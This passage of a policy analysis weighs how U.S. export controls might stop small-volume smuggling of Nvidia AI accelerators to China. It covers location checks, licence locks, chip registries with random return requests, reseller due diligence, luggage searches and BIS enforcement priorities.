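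Location verification would also take time to introduce. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee text gave the department up to a year after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the text for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

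The requirement would apply when a company exports or transfers a chip. It would do nothing about a card already in Shenzhen, and little about a used A100 that a private seller in another country hands to a courier. The seller should comply before sending the card abroad, but someone who ignores the licence requirement will probably ignore this one too.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim. Nvidia's decision to use Fleet Intelligence for government audits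 makes his account more believable, though keeping an inventory is easier than verifying a location cryptographically.

### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald, citing an earlier paper by Brass and Aarne, estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million. A network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. If it served a million chips, it would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, a tiny amount for a product that sells for $10,000 or more.

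Estimates of how long it would take differ more. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates it highly feasible but estimates two to four years. It says the H100's protection against being rolled back to older, less secure firmware is probably too weak, so a secure version might need new chips. In that case, the cards couriers can carry today would never have a trustworthy version of the check.

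Neither cost figure includes staff to investigate chips that stop responding. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal year 2027, so even the more expensive server network would take less than 3 percent of that budget. But Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of resources, and it would need staff to follow up if thousands of chips stopped responding without explanation.

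### The registered buyer has to answer for the card

A mandatory check would put pressure mainly on the company that registered the chip. The courier has usually finished the job before the missed checks raise suspicion, and the user in Shenzhen can stay offline. The registered buyer is still in Singapore, has signed for the chip and wants to buy more. If the buyer can't produce the chip, BIS can investigate and Nvidia can refuse further sales.

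This could make a large company much less willing to supply couriers. Six A100s might have brought a gross margin of about $60,000 in 2023. An operator with 2,000 of them owned hardware worth about $20 million at the usual price, and would be foolish to risk its future supply for a small gain. An employee who steals six cards might still find the risk worthwhile, because the employer would bear most of the consequences.

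A shop that registers six cards and passes all of them to a broker would be easy to spot, since none of its chips would respond to location checks. The owner might not care if the shop was temporary and didn't plan to buy again. A shop that normally resells cards can say it sold them to a customer, so the verifier would also need a record of each later sale.

The argument fails if a chip has no registered buyer. This is the case for chips from private sellers, old surplus stock and gaming cards, and couriers have used at least the first two sources. No published figure shows what share of carried chips comes from buyers whom a mandatory check would cover. If most come from second-hand sellers, smugglers would keep much of their supply for several years, even if the system worked perfectly for new data centre chips.

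### How many missing cards look normal?

Chips also disappear from service for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 chips would have about nine replacements a year:

2,000 × 0.0045 = 9

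Six stolen cards would raise the number of replacements in a year from an average of nine to about 15. Whether this looks suspicious depends on how much the number varies from year to year. If chips fail independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and an honest operator would have 15 or more replacements in about 4 percent of years.

Suppose an auditor investigates only when the number of lost chips is so high that an honest operator would reach it in fewer than 5 percent of years. The table applies this rule to fleets of different sizes. Its figures are simple calculations from the 0.45 percent rate, not published results.

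| Chips in the fleet | Expected replacements a year | Losses that trigger an investigation | Chance of an investigation if six cards are also stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 3 | 100 percent |
| 500 | 2.25 | 6 | 100 percent |
| 2,000 | 9 | 15 | 54 percent |
| 20,000 | 90 | 107 | About 14 percent |

The auditor would easily notice the theft of six cards from a fleet of 100, miss it almost half the time in a fleet of 2,000, and rarely notice it in a fleet of 20,000. False alarms would also lead to investigations of about 40 out of 1,000 honest operators every year, if each had 2,000 chips. A stricter rule would catch more thefts but lead to investigations of more honest operators.

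The actual numbers could easily be less favourable to the auditor. The 0.45 percent rate is based on only about five replacements a year at a single centre. Chips also stop responding during repairs, network faults and moves between servers. If each chip needs repair every two to five years, as Reuters' sources in China estimated, a fleet of 2,000 would need 400 to 1,000 repairs a year. If each repair took a week, between 8 and 19 chips would be unresponsive at any time, enough to hide six stolen ones for a while.

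But an auditor can ask for evidence about individual serial numbers instead of just counting cards. An operator that replaces a failed card should have either the broken card or a receipt showing that it went back to the manufacturer, and it would have neither for a stolen card. Six missing cards therefore look normal only if nobody asks for this evidence, and requesting papers on 15 cards would take little work. The operator could still claim to have thrown broken cards away, so the rules would have to require proof of disposal.

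A broker could also spread purchases among several suppliers. If ten operators, each with 2,000 chips, lost one card apiece, the expected total at each site would rise only from nine to ten. This would suit a broker who already avoids large orders, but it would require an accomplice at every site, and any of them could talk.

### Would small traders try to defeat the check?

Someone with enough technical skill could falsify the result of a location check, but the couriers, resellers and workshops in public reports have shown no such ability. Most customers in China have little need to falsify it, because a card that never responds to the check works just as well as one that sends a false response.

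A mandatory check would give the registered buyer abroad a stronger reason to cheat than the courier or the user, since only the buyer has to explain why the chips aren't responding. Data centre operators employ network engineers, so some of them would be better placed to attempt a technical attack on the check than a shopkeeper in Huaqiangbei. For six cards, though, reporting them as broken would be much easier.

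## Would other controls stop the trade?

A smuggled card still works if its owner ignores location checks. With a licence lock, the chip would stop working unless someone with the right cryptographic key regularly approved its use. The other proposed controls apply to people, for example by requiring owners to present their chips or shops to identify their customers.

### Chips that stop without a licence

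Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a lock called offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. His later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds the lock into the chip's circuits. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it can't do any useful work.
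2. The chip generates a new random number, which the owner passes to an authority that can approve its use.
3. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

None of this requires an internet connection, because someone can carry the number and the licence on a storage device. Petrie chose an expiring licence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

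The first step matters most for couriers, because a card in a suitcase has no power and would arrive in Shenzhen with an allowance of zero. A buyer who tested it before paying would see at once that it didn't work. The lock would therefore affect a sale of one card as much as a sale of 6,000.

The authority would still be relying on the owner to report truthfully where a card was. A dishonest owner abroad could continue applying for licences for cards it had sold, so the authority would also need location checks or inspections. But the owner would have to keep helping the buyer for as long as the card was in use, which is a much greater commitment than a single sale.

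The firmware version needs a chip that verifies its firmware, blocks older versions and has secure memory that keeps data without power. Petrie thought existing chips with these features could support it within a year. The H100 verifies its firmware, but its block on older versions is probably too weak. A manufacturer also can't update a card that is already offline in China. The version built into the circuits requires new chips, which take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones. The A100s that often appear in records of small purchases would keep working.

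The hardware itself would be cheap. Each lock circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on a chip like the H100. Petrie designed the locks to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and a broker with six cards is a far weaker opponent. He acknowledges that the firmware version could fail against a sophisticated physical attack.

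Most of the burden would fall on lawful owners, whose chips could stop working because of a design flaw. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. But the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre would need new licences after a power cut before it could resume work. Highly secure sites would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data with each request, and their operators may worry about what else the data contains.

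*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes chips that need regular signatures to keep working. The proposal is meant to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small pariah states, so the paper's case for them doesn't depend on the China trade.

The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but it would not require a licence lock. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, originally planned to include "boot locks", which stop a chip from starting, according to the headline of HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he now intends to propose a law in 2027 under which advanced processors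 would need a licence to operate.

### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia publicly rejected such controls in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes his warning that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber pointed out that Nvidia's products are also used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous.

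Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, though this doesn't make its security argument wrong. Foreign customers might well avoid a chip that an American authority could shut down. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's internet regulator had just questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replied that a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, whereas location software would be transparent, under the owner's control and separate from the chip's calculations. This defence is reasonable for location checks but not for licence locks, which have to be able to stop the calculations and would be useless if the owner could turn them off.

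Petrie's design addresses part of the objection. The main version stores no secret on the chip for a hacker to steal, and its circuits are simple enough that outsiders could audit them. The design also has no shutdown command to intercept.

The greater danger is an attack on the authority that issues licences. If an attacker destroyed every copy of its keys, the chips would stop working permanently. A thief with the keys could license any chip. Petrie proposes backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must approve each licence. These measures make an attack harder, but a company or government abroad would still depend on other people's permission to use hardware it had bought.

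Limiting the lock to data centre accelerators would exempt most of the machines on Nvidia's list, but also the gaming and workstation cards that couriers can carry. Stopping the small-volume trade alone can hardly justify the burden on lawful owners, so the case for a lock depends mainly on how much it would reduce bulk diversion.

### A registry and random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners prove they still have their chips by sending some in. BIS would keep a chip registry, pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a short deadline, such as 24 to 48 hours, to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the serial numbers, look for swapped labels and replicas, and send the chips back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

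Unlike a location check, a return request works for a card that is switched off or still in its box. It could therefore cover the distributors and computer assemblers that have supplied at least one broker of small lots.

Suppose a reseller in Malaysia has 500 registered H100 cards and has secretly passed six of them to a broker. BIS asks for ten. The chance that all ten are still there is:

(494 ÷ 500) × (493 ÷ 499) × … × (485 ÷ 491) ≈ 0.885

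So the request has about an 11 percent chance of finding at least one missing card. If 50 cards are missing, the chance rises to about 65 percent. The table gives more results from the same calculation.

| Registered cards | Missing cards | Cards requested | Chance of finding at least one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 percent |
| 500 | 6 | 10 | About 11 percent |
| 500 | 6 | 159 | About 90 percent |
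| 500 | 50 | 10 | About 65 percent |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | About 52 percent |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 100 percent |

Repeated requests help. If BIS asked for ten cards every month, it would have about a 77 percent chance of discovering the loss within a year, but the reseller would have to send in 120 cards. Avellar and Grunewald say the programme would add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already swap out, which is about two a year for a fleet of 500. At that rate BIS would almost never notice six missing cards. The programme can't catch thefts of this size at a large reseller and still be a light burden.

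Small shops are easier to test, as the last row shows, but only if the owner still answers letters. Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shell companies in third countries disappear after sending chips on to China.

As with location checks, the registry would have to record every resale, and each new owner would have to accept the same duty. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all foreign governments and re-exporters would cooperate. Inspectors would also have to check what happened to scrapped cards, a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues say has no purely technical solution.

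The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could lend owners replacement chips to reduce disruption. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but they base this on their own judgement rather than a trial. They were also considering state-linked buyers, shell companies and professional brokers, so the rating may not apply to an employee who steals six cards once.

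### Checks at small resellers abroad

A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, handle many sales of Nvidia's chips and supply small resellers scattered around the world. These resellers probably have the least incentive to question a customer, since a lost sale hurts them immediately and they may have no direct relationship with Nvidia to protect.

Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to investigate high-risk customers more thoroughly. The exporter would record a company's owners and directors, the intended use of the chips and the address of the data centre, then compare the names with American sanctions lists. This could expose a front company, but it would do little to stop a person with no record from buying six cards in his own name, because six cards is a plausible order for a small laboratory.

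The two researchers also suggest independent audits of these checks when a customer buys more than a certain number of chips in 12 months, but they don't name the number. A threshold of ten would miss the student's load, while a threshold of two would put small laboratories and start-ups through the same process as large customers. Most people who buy a few accelerators aren't smugglers, so the lower threshold would require a great deal of effort per smuggled card.

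A purchase limit has a similar problem. A shop can refuse to sell more than two cards to one person, but it can't tell what that person bought elsewhere unless all shops share their records, which would amount to a chip registry.

American policy has tended to exempt small quantities. The Biden administration's rule on global chip exports had licence exceptions for low volumes, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the American law firm Jenner & Block. The firm listed removing these exceptions as one option for the Trump administration.

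More simply, shops could record each buyer's identity and the serial number of each accelerator. This would take a few minutes per sale and wouldn't stop a first purchase. But if a card later turned up in Shenzhen, an investigator could trace it past the distributor to the last recorded buyer, and a broker who bought cards every month would leave a record of repeated purchases.

Since November 2026, BIS has required a licence for chips going to Singapore and four other countries. This could reduce supply more directly, since it applies before a shop receives the card, but it is also much more expensive for the industry. In July Nvidia said the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

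### Searching luggage and removing listings

Random luggage searches would have to be very frequent to hurt the trade. If officers searched one traveller in a hundred, a broker who sent a courier every week would lose a shipment about once every two years. At 2023 prices, the expected loss would be $600 a trip, the same as the student's fee and one percent of the gross margin. At least 99 percent of searches, and probably far more, would delay people carrying nothing of interest.

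Officers would also need to recognise an accelerator, which can look like an ordinary graphics card, and have a reason under local law to keep it. In Singapore or Hong Kong that reason might be a false or missing declaration. Chinese customs officers are better placed to catch the chips because every successful delivery has to pass them, but they enforce Beijing's policy, so the United States can't rely on them.

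For parcels, customs agencies could use software to search shipping declarations for the names of restricted chips. C4ADS found its 50 shipments because the documents named the chips. This search would be cheap and wouldn't delay other parcels, but it would miss any parcel with a false description. A tip about a particular traveller or sender would be more useful than either method.

Removing online listings depends on Chinese platforms. The sale is legal in China, as the Financial Times also reported, so Taobao and Douyin have no obvious duty to remove them. There appear to be no reports of a platform doing so because of American export controls. Beijing could order the removals, but has shown little interest in stopping ordinary resale.

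Removing public offers would cost the platforms little. Some first-time buyers might give up, and fewer people might lose deposits to swindlers, but regular buyers could still use chat groups and personal contacts. A general ban would also affect people whose A100s entered China before the controls. American investigators might lose more than they gained, since public offers are among the few traces that small sellers leave.

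### Has anyone prosecuted a courier?

No public report appears to describe anyone in any country being charged with carrying AI accelerators in luggage. Cases could exist in local court records, and customs fines might go unreported. The closest known case is the Hong Kong one, in which two people drove ordinary chips towards the mainland.

The known American prosecutions involve hundreds of chips or more. The smallest case in Epoch AI's list that led to charges is Janford Realtor, with 400 A100s. The list's two smaller cases, the Shenzhen merchant and the student, came from a newspaper investigation. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Jing Chen, one of the four Janford defendants, was in the United States on a student visa.

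All four lived in the United States, where federal agents could arrest them. The student who flew from Singapore apparently never had to enter the country, and extradition would take a lot of effort for a case involving only six chips.

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced another case, Operation Gatekeeper, against a US-based smuggling operation, according to The Wire China. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

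Rewards for informants could make smaller cases easier to bring. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval at the time of that report. If a broker paid a fine of $60,000, roughly the purchase price of six A100s in 2023, an informant would receive $6,000 to $18,000, or 10 to 30 times what the student earned for his trip. The informant would receive nothing if the broker lived in China and never paid the fine.

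The bill would also require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Many tips about single cards could take investigators away from larger cases.

### Where should BIS spend its money?

Avellar and Grunewald blame the agency's difficulties on a relatively small budget and outdated technology. They think even the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully resolve these difficulties. They therefore want accredited private auditors to do some of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

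The amounts of computing power involved are a reason to concentrate on large schemes. By the end of 2025, the alleged diversions that Epoch AI counted came to about a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself. The Supermicro case alone involves about 80,000 chips, which is more than 28 years of small-volume trade at 2,800 chips a year. If BIS spent a tenth of the requested budget on small lots and stopped all 2,800 chips, it would pay about $16,000 per chip, while an A100 cost about $10,000 abroad in 2023.

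The opposing argument is that small sales sustain the market. They give resellers regular income, keep repair workshops busy and help traders meet customers who may later want a server. They also supply buyers who need only a few chips. C4ADS treats purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes as a separate route for restricted chips, and some of these institutions work for the military. A policy that ignores small lots makes no attempt to deny chips to such buyers.

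The second part of this argument is stronger than the first, because no investigation has shown that bulk smugglers need the small trade to survive. Small sellers may instead depend on bulk smugglers. If most shops in Shenzhen get their cards from bulk importers, a successful case against one importer could keep more cards off the market than dozens of airport arrests.

BIS can also focus on the brokers within the small trade. A courier who makes one trip carries six cards, while a broker who sends someone every week moves 312 a year, not far below the 400 in the smallest case that American prosecutors are known to have brought.
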